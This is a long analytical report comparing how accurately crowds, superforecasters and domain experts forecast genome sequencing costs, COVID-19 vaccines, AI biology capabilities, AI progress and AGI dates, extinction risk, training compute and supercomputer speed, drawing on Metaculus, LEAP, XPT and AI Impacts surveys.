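Part of that gap may come from how Metaculus combined the forecasts. It used the median for the Pros but its weighted and recalibrated Metaculus Prediction for the public. In a later copy of Metaculus' *What will be the cost of sequencing a full human genome*, the ordinary median of the public's forecasts appears to have been $341 for 2023 and $215 for 2025, only about 4 and 12 percent below the Pros' medians. Some people may also have changed their forecasts in the meantime, so the method of combining them may not explain the whole gap.

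The Pros mostly reasoned from the recent fall in costs of about 15 percent a year. They then considered how soon NHGRI's centres would adopt a new machine that its manufacturer, Illumina, promised would sequence a genome for $200, and whether a rival, Ultima Genomics, would deliver what it claimed. One Pro noted a colleague's point that NHGRI's figures had taken three years to reflect an earlier machine, which Illumina had promised would sequence a genome for $1,000. Such details can improve a forecast, and the Pros found them without being geneticists.

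The forecasters also read one another's comments and changed their forecasts in response, so their forecasts were not independent. Metaculus describes this as the most common behaviour it observed. The forecasters expected the cost to reach $100 around 2030, and most expected it to be below $50 by 2052. They assumed there would be no further technological break like the one in 2008, which is a large assumption given that precedent.

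Crowds on the same platform could also disagree with each other. In Metaculus' *What will be the cost of sequencing a whole human genome* (2022), 47 people gave a median of $118 for 2026. Combined with the $215 forecast for 2025, this implies that the cost would fall by 45 percent in one year, three times the rate the Pros described. Different people answered the two questions at different times, so the forecasts needn't be consistent. But the result of comparing the crowd with experts would depend on which question was used.

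### What happens when the official series stops

Nobody can properly score the 2023 and 2025 forecasts against the data series the forecasters had available, because that series still ended in 2022 as of August 2026. The series is Our World in Data's *Cost of sequencing a full human genome* (2023), which takes its figures from NHGRI. If the data run out, the tournament's usual rules let Metaculus use another credible source or declare a question ambiguous. The page for *What will be the cost of sequencing a full human genome*, by casens (2022), gives a resolution date of 18 March 2025, too early for a full-year 2025 figure.

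A similar question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the cost of sequencing a human genome drop below $100* (2022), also produced no score. The organisers planned to use NHGRI's figures up to September 2023 but suspended the question without giving a reason on its page.

Using a different source for sequencing costs could easily change whether the Pros or the public were right. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question in September 2022, some companies already claimed that they could sequence a genome for $100. NHGRI's last figure for raw sequence, from May 2022, implies a cost of about $540. These costs differ by a factor of more than five, while the Pros' and the public's forecasts never differed by more than a factor of 1.3.

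The difference may reflect which costs each figure includes rather than exaggeration by the companies. NHGRI counts labour, overheads and equipment, spreading the cost of machines over three years, but leaves out most later data analysis. A company may count only what its customers spend on materials. If Metaculus resolved the question using company prices, it would favour whoever had forecast the lowest cost, even if the Pros had predicted NHGRI's series better.

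### COVID-19 vaccines

In the summer of 2020, people forecasting a COVID-19 vaccine had no comparable data series to extrapolate. For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022) asked trained forecasters and specialists in vaccines and infectious disease for probabilities on these and related questions each month from July to September.

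The researchers combined the answers in a linear pool, which averages the probabilities people give to each outcome. When people disagree, the combined forecast is spread widely and includes some probability for outcomes that only a few of them expect.

The pool accurately predicted when the US Food and Drug Administration would approve a vaccine. It was less accurate about efficacy, giving too little weight to the high levels that the approved vaccines achieved. It also underestimated how quickly a treatment would be shown to improve survival.

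Both trained forecasters and specialists tended to underestimate how quickly the vaccines would be developed and how effective they would be. This may be partly because most earlier vaccines had taken many years to develop. The pooled forecast was still more accurate than a typical individual's, but averaging couldn't remove an error that both groups shared.

### When AI would match virologists on a test

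Forecasters had even less history to go on when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In its 2025 study, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated when LLMs would reach certain capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

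Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to a check by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The institute thinks LLMs had probably also reached a second capability on its list.

The experts and the superforecasters broadly agreed, and most were wrong by at least five years. Of the experts, 78 percent had doctorates and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, so they can fairly be called domain experts on the content of the test. But the date depended heavily on how fast AI was improving, and their training wouldn't necessarily have helped them judge that.

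The participants also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI had matched the best virologists on the test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Once AI had met that condition, a forecaster who stood by those answers should have raised their estimate to about 1.5 percent.

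A different group gave its forecasts after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test. Its median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, for nearly the same event. This is a reason to be careful with people's predictions of how an event would change their own estimates. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, since the people were different and some may not have known about the test result.

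### Forecasting a laboratory trial

That second group forecast the result of a randomised trial. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs available in mid-2025. The main outcome was the share who completed all three of the most important tasks.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

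| Median forecast of the share who would succeed | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. All three groups of forecasters overestimated the novices, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated them most. People who find a task routine may forget how hard it is for a beginner, though the study didn't test that explanation.

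The superforecasters' lead over the experts is uncertain, because the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 percent of the samples. They call the ordering robust, but that seems too strong if the order could have changed in almost a quarter of the samples.

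Which group was more accurate also depends on whether we judge their forecasts of the success rates or of the LLMs' effect. The superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The actual rate was slightly lower with LLMs, so the virologists were closer on the proportional effect, though they were far too optimistic about what novices could do.

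The trial gives only an imprecise estimate of how much LLMs helped. Five of the 76 people without LLMs succeeded, as did four of the 77 with them. If the true success rate with LLMs had been 16 percent, as the superforecasters expected, the chance of so few successes would have been less than 1 percent. But a rough 95 percent range for the ratio of the success rate with LLMs to the rate without them runs from 0.2 to 2.8, which includes the doubling the superforecasters expected. The trial is therefore better evidence that forecasters overestimated the novices than that they overestimated the help from LLMs.

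In the 2025 study, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but in this one they overestimated how much it would help people with practical work. Someone who raised every forecast about AI and biology because of the first study would have done worse on the second.

### How opinions narrowed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

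The spread of opinion changed more. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Parry and colleagues report substantially narrower ranges in the second survey and suggest that both the results and other people's forecasts helped produce the consensus. The study can't separate the two effects, because every group that saw the results also saw other people's forecasts. If the ranges narrowed mainly because people adjusted to one another's forecasts, the narrowing isn't evidence that the estimates became more accurate.

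Forecasters' accuracy on the trial was only weakly related to their estimates of the risk. The 15 people who best forecast the trial's results initially gave a median risk of 0.18 percent, close to everyone else's. Their median later fell to 0.10 percent.

The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Before the results, their median forecast of the LLM group's success rate in 2025 was 27 percent. Afterwards, they expected 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. For 2026, the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was only 6 to 7.5 percent, although one extra success in a group of 77 would move the result by 1.3 points.

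The forecasters agreed this closely after seeing the results of one trial and each other's forecasts. Their forecasts will be accurate only if the next result is close to the last one. Sequencing costs, for example, stayed near their trend after 2004 but departed from it after 2007.

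## How far the public, skilled forecasters and experts agree about AI

The best evidence on how much experts, superforecasters and the US public disagree about AI comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of all three groups. All respondents see the same background notes and past figures before forecasting, which probably anchors them and brings the groups' forecasts somewhat closer together.

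### Gaps between the groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, which supply the first two rows of the table below. The other two rows come from a survey in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These two rows concern a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR rates software tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them, and estimates the longest task a model completes at a given success rate, here 80 percent.

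| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Longest task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

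Experts usually expect faster progress than the public does. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 percent. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, experts expected a top score of 75 percent by the end of 2030 and the public expected 50 percent.

Murphy and colleagues compared the public, superforecasters and experts on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly means faster progress. The public expected significantly less progress than experts in 71 percent of the forecasts and significantly more in 21 percent. Superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts in 26 percent and significantly more in 4 percent. The remaining differences were not statistically significant. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because each date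 and each percentile counts as a separate forecast.

Superforecasters differ significantly from experts on few forecasts partly because there are few superforecasters in the sample. LEAP has about 1,400 members of the public but only 60 superforecasters, so a gap of the same size is much more likely to be significant for the public. A better comparison uses Cliff's delta, which doesn't grow with the sample. Across all possible pairs of one expert and one member of the other group, delta is the share in which the expert forecasts more progress minus the share in which the expert forecasts less. Over all the forecasts, delta was 0.16 for the public and 0.098 for superforecasters. Ignoring ties, a random expert would expect more progress than a random member of the public 58 percent of the time, and more than a random superforecaster 55 percent of the time.

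By this measure, superforecasters are closer to the experts than the public is, but their gap with the experts is still about three fifths as large as the public's. A 58 percent chance also seems modest for what Murphy and colleagues call "much faster" progress, a phrase that fits some of the medians better than it fits the groups as a whole.

This pattern has exceptions. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 2.5 percent of sales in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6 percent, though it expected a smaller share than experts did by 2040. The average member of the public also predicted that 26 percent of the panel would judge progress "rapid" in 2030, while the average expert predicted 23 percent. (The institute at first misreported these predicted vote shares as probabilities.) Superforecasters expected much higher sales of AI-discovered drugs than experts did, and they expect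 AI to do eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts do.

The table's last two rows also show that groups can agree about the near future but disagree about later years. All three groups gave nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026, but the public's median date for eight-hour tasks is nine years later than the superforecasters'. The longest task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public's medians imply that task length will double in about eight months, then take a decade to double another one and a half times. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no respondent expects this pattern.

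The public may forecast slower AI progress partly because some people don't understand the questions or don't try. Murphy and colleagues tested this with 832 people who had earlier forecast 24 events less than six months ahead, such as Meta's share price and the US temperature ranking for a given month. They split these people into a more accurate and a less accurate half. The halves did not differ significantly on 50 percent of the 68 AI forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28 percent and more on 22 percent.

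The correlations between past accuracy and individual AI forecasts were weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. Less accurate people tended to expect more self-driving trips and more electricity use by AI, while more accurate people tended to expect more investment and more use of AI companions. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to explain why the public's forecasts are lower. A lack of knowledge about AI could still explain it, because someone can be good at forecasting share prices without knowing what current models can do. LEAP's public sample is also unusually engaged, so it probably leaves out the least attentive people.

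### Disagreement among experts

Experts disagree with one another more than their median differs from the public's. The table compares the gap between the two medians with the range that contains the middle half of the experts' forecasts.

| Question | Middle half of experts | Width of that range | Gap between expert and public medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of trips, 2030 | 10% to 40% | 30 points | 8 points |
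| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 9% to 30% | 21 points | 8 points |
| AI-discovered share of drug sales, 2040 | 10% to 50% | 40 points | 10 points |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid", 2030 | 10% to 30% | 20 points | 3 points |

The public's median falls inside the experts' middle half in every row except FrontierMath. A forecast of 12 percent for self-driving trips, for example, gives little indication of whether an expert made it. On FrontierMath, the public's forecast of 50 percent was below the experts' middle half, because a quarter of experts expected a score of 60 percent or less. The superforecasters' 8 percent for self-driving trips was also below the experts' middle half, so superforecasters can be further from experts than the public is.

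These ranges cover only the experts' best guesses. Most experts are also unsure of their own forecasts, so Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' full probability distributions and split the pool's variance into the average variance within each expert's distribution and the variance between experts' central forecasts. For work hours in 2030, the pool had a standard deviation of 22 points, with 53 percent of the variance within experts and 47 percent between them. In standard deviations, a typical expert's own uncertainty was about 16 points and the disagreement between experts was about 15. The eight-point gap between the experts and the public is about half as large as either.

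Across all the questions that allow this calculation, disagreement between individuals made up 51 percent of the variance for experts and 63 percent for the public. Members of the public gave narrower ranges than experts did, relative to how much they disagreed with each other.

Most experts agree on a minimum for such questions, but not on a single number. Three quarters of them expected AI to assist with at least 9 percent of work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 4 percent or so in late 2024. Three quarters also expected AI to use at least 5 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1 percent. The public's median forecast for work hours, 10 percent, is also above the experts' minimum, so the groups agree that use will at least double, but there is no agreement on how far it will go.

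Some of the experts' disagreement is about what the questions mean, so two experts who expect the same events can give very different probabilities. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems. The experts' median forecast was 60 percent by 2040, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 30 to 81 percent. Those with high forecasts tended to count anything that really sped up human work as substantial assistance. Those with low forecasts tended to interpret the phrase more strictly, and one pointed out that the rules required a contribution people probably couldn't have made without AI.

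Profession explains little of the spread in the LEAP experts' forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is weak evidence that the professions agree, since each group had only about 60 to 120 members.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found that researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced models. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common either view is, but LEAP could easily have missed such a split because its industry group mixes staff of the leading AI companies with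 many others. Only 8 percent of its expert respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18 percent of the people invited. Weighting raises the lab staff's influence to 16 percent, but this helps only if those who answered think like those who didn't. The heads of the leading companies, who had mostly predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029, expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert.

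### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, attract the most attention and are the hardest to compare. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are close, but they depend on a condition that is easy to overlook.

Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80 percent in both groups. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

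The experts' median answers were an 80 percent chance that AGI happens at all and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does. Multiplying these gives a 40 percent overall chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). This is halfway between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057. The calculation is rough because it treats the medians as one person's beliefs, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what they said.

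The definition of AGI is also demanding. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A reader who saw only the footnote would misunderstand what the panel was asked.

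The wording of a question can shift AI researchers' forecasts by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and it published the latest results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

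The survey's date for when machines could do every occupation was 56 years later than its date for when they could do every task better and more cheaply. It should have been no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the way they asked the questions may account for part of it. "Every task" may make people think of tasks that AI is already learning, while "every occupation" may make them think of nurses and judges.

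The previous round, in 2023, showed the same pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The wording even affects how quickly experts seem to be changing their minds. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 12 years closer, from 2059, while the date for occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164.

A crowd with a median date of 2070 would be 28 years later than the experts' latest date for tasks and 28 years earlier than their date for occupations. A writer could therefore describe the crowd as too cautious or too excited by choosing which date to compare it with. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier task dates have been reported far more widely than those for occupations. It proposes combining both into one estimate and showing the range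 that contains the middle half of the researchers' answers. That would make selective quotation harder, though an average of two contradictory answers is difficult to interpret.

Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its latest survey, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample was drawn from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

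A much smaller poll suggests that many researchers now expect AGI far sooner, at least under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these researchers, 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five. A news site's online poll of this size deserves little weight as a measure of the field. The definition alone could also explain much of the gap with LEAP, since a model can do a wide range of tasks well and still fall short of the best professionals in many occupations.

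Metaculus' volunteers have also given early dates. Since 2020 they have forecast when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system must, among other things, pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model car. The median forecast was about fifty years away in 2020, but it had moved to the early 2030s by 2024 and was still there in July 2026.

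Metaculus' date is therefore about ten years before the earlier of AI Impacts' two dates and at least fifteen years before LEAP's. LEAP's public sample usually expects slower progress than experts do, while Metaculus' volunteers, who are unusually interested in AI, appear to expect faster progress. So a crowd can expect faster or slower progress than experts, depending on who is in it. The definitions also differ, and nobody has asked the LEAP panel Metaculus' question, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to differences between the forecasters.

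### Whether the gaps are closing

In both 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the "technological Richter scale", which the writer Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. The figures below are the average expected levels among people who answered both times.

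| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because superforecasters moved in the same direction as experts, but further. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Superforecasters had been about as close to the public as to the experts, but by 2026 they were much closer to the experts.

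The convergence between superforecasters and experts has at least two possible causes. Superforecasters may have responded more strongly to the same nine months of AI news, or they may have read the experts' forecasts, which the institute published during that time. Most individuals changed their answers little, with 74 percent staying within one level. A single repeated question is also weak evidence of a trend.

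The 2022 XPT allows a rough comparison with earlier forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) covers a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed by a given year. Superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance for 2050, and experts of all kinds gave 45.5 percent. By the arithmetic used above, LEAP's superforecasters now give about 40 percent by 2047 and its experts about 40 percent by 2050. If the two questions are comparable, nearly all of the convergence came from superforecasters. That assumption is doubtful, because the XPT question depends on one philosopher's opinion and no more than 15 experts answered it.

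Debate has barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on the danger from AI, as opposed to its progress. After months of discussion in the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Few people in either group had changed their minds much.

The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks on the question. By the end they understood one another's positions better, but the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

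One explanation is that the two sides start from different base rates. Sceptics start from how rarely anything has threatened the whole of humanity and how slowly societies usually change, and they want strong evidence to move away from that. Worried experts think there is no useful precedent for a technology more capable than people. An argument that assumes either starting point won't persuade someone who rejects it. The collaboration gives this explanation some support, because the two sides' forecasts were much closer over very long periods. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave about a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the worried group about 40 percent, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about how fast things would happen.

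Selection may also help explain the gap between experts and superforecasters, since the XPT's way of recruiting experts probably attracted the more worried ones. But the AI Impacts survey, which invited researchers because of their publications, also found considerable worry. Portfolio reports a median estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26 percent of researchers put the chance at 25 percent or more. This question covers more outcomes than the XPT's. Also, only a tenth of those invited replied, so worried researchers may still be overrepresented. Selection probably explains only part of the gap.

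It seems to matter less for forecasts of progress. In LEAP, 28 percent of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the group less weight, which hardly changed the overall results.

The remaining explanation is that the two sides expect much the same in the next few years, so events give them little reason to change their minds. Suppose one person thinks a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance and another 0.12 percent, and both agree that some new result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. When the result appears, each should multiply their odds by ten, which raises the first person's probability to 71 percent and the second's to 1.2 percent. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between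 them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

Evidence can bring worried people and sceptics together only if they expect different things. If a worried person gave some event by 2030 a 60 percent chance and a sceptic gave it 5 percent, the outcome would be evidence against one of their views. The XPT's organisers found few such disagreements among their short-term questions. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed by only six minutes in their forecasts of the longest task that AI would complete by the end of 2026.

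## Forecasts of training compute and algorithmic efficiency

The capabilities of AI models depend partly on how much compute developers use to train them and how efficiently they use it. Forecasters have been predicting both for years, and many of their target dates have passed. Most of the evidence on compute compares two crowds, Metaculus' Pro Forecasters and its public users. Experts also made forecasts in the XPT, but these covered spending, computing prices and efficiency rather than training compute itself.

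### How outsiders estimate training compute

Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes, so groups such as Epoch AI have to estimate it. The estimate is simple if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. For each training token, processing the text takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

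An outsider without those numbers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. The guesses below are invented.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Top speed of each chip, FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Share of top speed achieved | 30% | 45% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days |
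| **Training compute, FLOP** | **7.8 × 10²⁵** | **4.7 × 10²⁶** |

No single guess varies by more than a factor of two, but the results differ by a factor of six.

If the hardware is secret too, researchers can estimate the model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This assumes that the model used compute about as efficiently as the others, so the estimate can't show whether efficiency has improved.

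Published figures can also be wrong. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's background notes for a question on 10²⁷ FLOP suggest that developers have trained leading models with about 10²⁶ FLOP since GPT-4 in March 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Estimates of the growth rate also vary. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that the compute used to train the most advanced models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) covered a broader set of models and put the doubling time at about six months, or about ten months for the largest models. Epoch AI has since estimated that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months.

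Growth in training compute could still speed up or slow down. Epoch AI allows for uncertainty in hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and how developers divide compute among models when it projects how many models will pass various compute thresholds.

### The largest training run

The Metaculus question *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* opened in October 2022 as part of the Our World in Data tournament. The table compares the two crowds' medians with Epoch AI's estimates for the largest known models.

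| Largest training run by the end of | Pro Forecasters | Public | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ (Google's Gemini Ultra) |
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) |

For 2025, the Pros' forecast was too low by a factor of 17 and the public's by a factor of about 8. The public's forecast was closer in both years, but two dates on one question are not enough to show that the public is better at forecasting compute.

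A language model compiled the table's medians from Metaculus' published forecasts and may have made mistakes, but the medians fit the forecasters' written reasoning. Metaculus reports that the forecasters expected compute to double about every ten months, and the medians imply doubling every 11 months for the Pros and every 10 for the public.

The outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates, not official resolutions. Under the tournament's usual rules, a question resolves to the first credible figure from Our World in Data, regardless of later revisions, so an estimate that researchers later abandon could still determine the result. But correcting an ordinary estimation error would probably not make either forecast accurate. Even if Grok 4 used only a third as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the public's median would be too low by a factor of 2.5 and the Pros' by a factor of nearly six.

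Much of the error was already present in 2023, when the Pros' forecasts were too low by a factor of about 8 and the public's by about 4. One reason is that forecasters didn't know how much compute developers had already used, so they had to estimate that as well as future growth. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the question opened, but it didn't release the model until March 2023 and has never published its compute. The forecasters discussed GPT-4 and knew that its compute was secret.

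They also underestimated growth. When they made their forecasts, the largest training run of known size was Google's Minerva, a mathematics model released in mid-2022, at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows what each published growth rate implied for the end of 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Error against 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 29 times too high |
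| 6 months | 4 times | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times too low |
| 10 months | 2.3 times | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 10 times too low |

Extrapolating the six-month doubling would have been much more accurate than either crowd's forecast. But someone in 2022 had no obvious reason to prefer it to the ten-month figure, which came from larger models and so seemed more relevant. As with sequencing costs, accuracy depended more on which trend was chosen than on the calculation. The crowds may have taken their ten-month rate from the researchers who published it. If so, any agreement between crowd and experts on this question would be the result of copying.

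The forecasters considered faster growth, but mainly as a possible result of self-improving AI. They expected growth to slow later, possibly starting between 2025 and 2040, to the rate at which chips become cheaper. They also thought developers might run short of training data or turn to methods that use compute more efficiently.

### The fastest supercomputer

Pro and public forecasters both overestimated supercomputer speed on Metaculus' *What will be the speed (in FLOPS) of the fastest supercomputer* (2022). For 2025, the Pros' median forecast was 4.1 exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second) and the public's was 4.5. The fastest machine on that year's lists, El Capitan, reached about 1.8 exaFLOPS, so the forecasts were too high by factors of about 2.3 and 2.5.

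One Pro started with the 1.1 exaFLOPS of Frontier, the fastest supercomputer in 2022, and applied the average growth rate since 2011, 1.53 times a year. That gives 3.9 exaFLOPS for 2025, close to the Pros' median. He also considered the faster rate since 1993, 1.74 times a year, but thought it would require spending on supercomputers to rise too quickly.

A small mistake in his reasoning happened to help him. He said that if chips give 1.35 times as much speed per dollar each year, the two growth rates would require spending to rise by about 20 or 40 percent a year. He seems to have subtracted the rates instead of dividing them. Dividing gives 13 and 29 percent. These lower figures would have made the faster rate look more plausible, and that rate would have led to a forecast of 5.8 exaFLOPS.

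A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only 1.6, closer than either crowd's forecast. For training compute, it would have been too low by a factor of more than 180. Neither always extending the trend nor always expecting no change would have worked for both questions.

The two quantities diverged because they cover different kinds of computing. *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) uses the highest speed in each year's TOP500 lists, which rank machines by their speed on a standard numerical test. Owners have to submit their machines to be ranked, and companies that build large clusters of AI chips rarely do. The AI race could therefore lead to much larger training runs without adding a faster machine to the lists.

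The Pros expected that race to bring more money into supercomputers. They knew that new machines often start below their planned speed and that US government projects tend to run late, but they didn't lower their forecasts enough. They also expected at least one Chinese machine as fast as the best American ones, but none has appeared at the top of the list.

### Spending and the price of computing

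Training compute equals spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Participants in the XPT forecast how much a developer would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. The expert median includes people from other fields because too few AI specialists answered to be reported separately. About a third of the experts specialised in subjects other than AI or general existential risk.

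By the end of 2024, Metaculus had settled one date of its question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* at $178 million, which gives a rough outcome for comparison. If that question counts costs in the same way as the one the superforecasters and experts answered, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of at least five and the experts by a factor of at least three. The two groups roughly agreed, with forecasts closer to each other than to the outcome.

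The 17 people who answered the Metaculus question did better, with a median of $128 million. Half of the combined forecast's probability lay between $60 million and $214 million, a range that includes the outcome. They probably forecast later than the XPT's participants, when more was known about the cost of large models.

In their written arguments, XPT participants gave several reasons for expecting so little spending. Some noted that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. Others thought that the end of "easy money" would make companies such as Meta and Google more careful. Several cited research on Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's DeepMind. That research suggested that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text available. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

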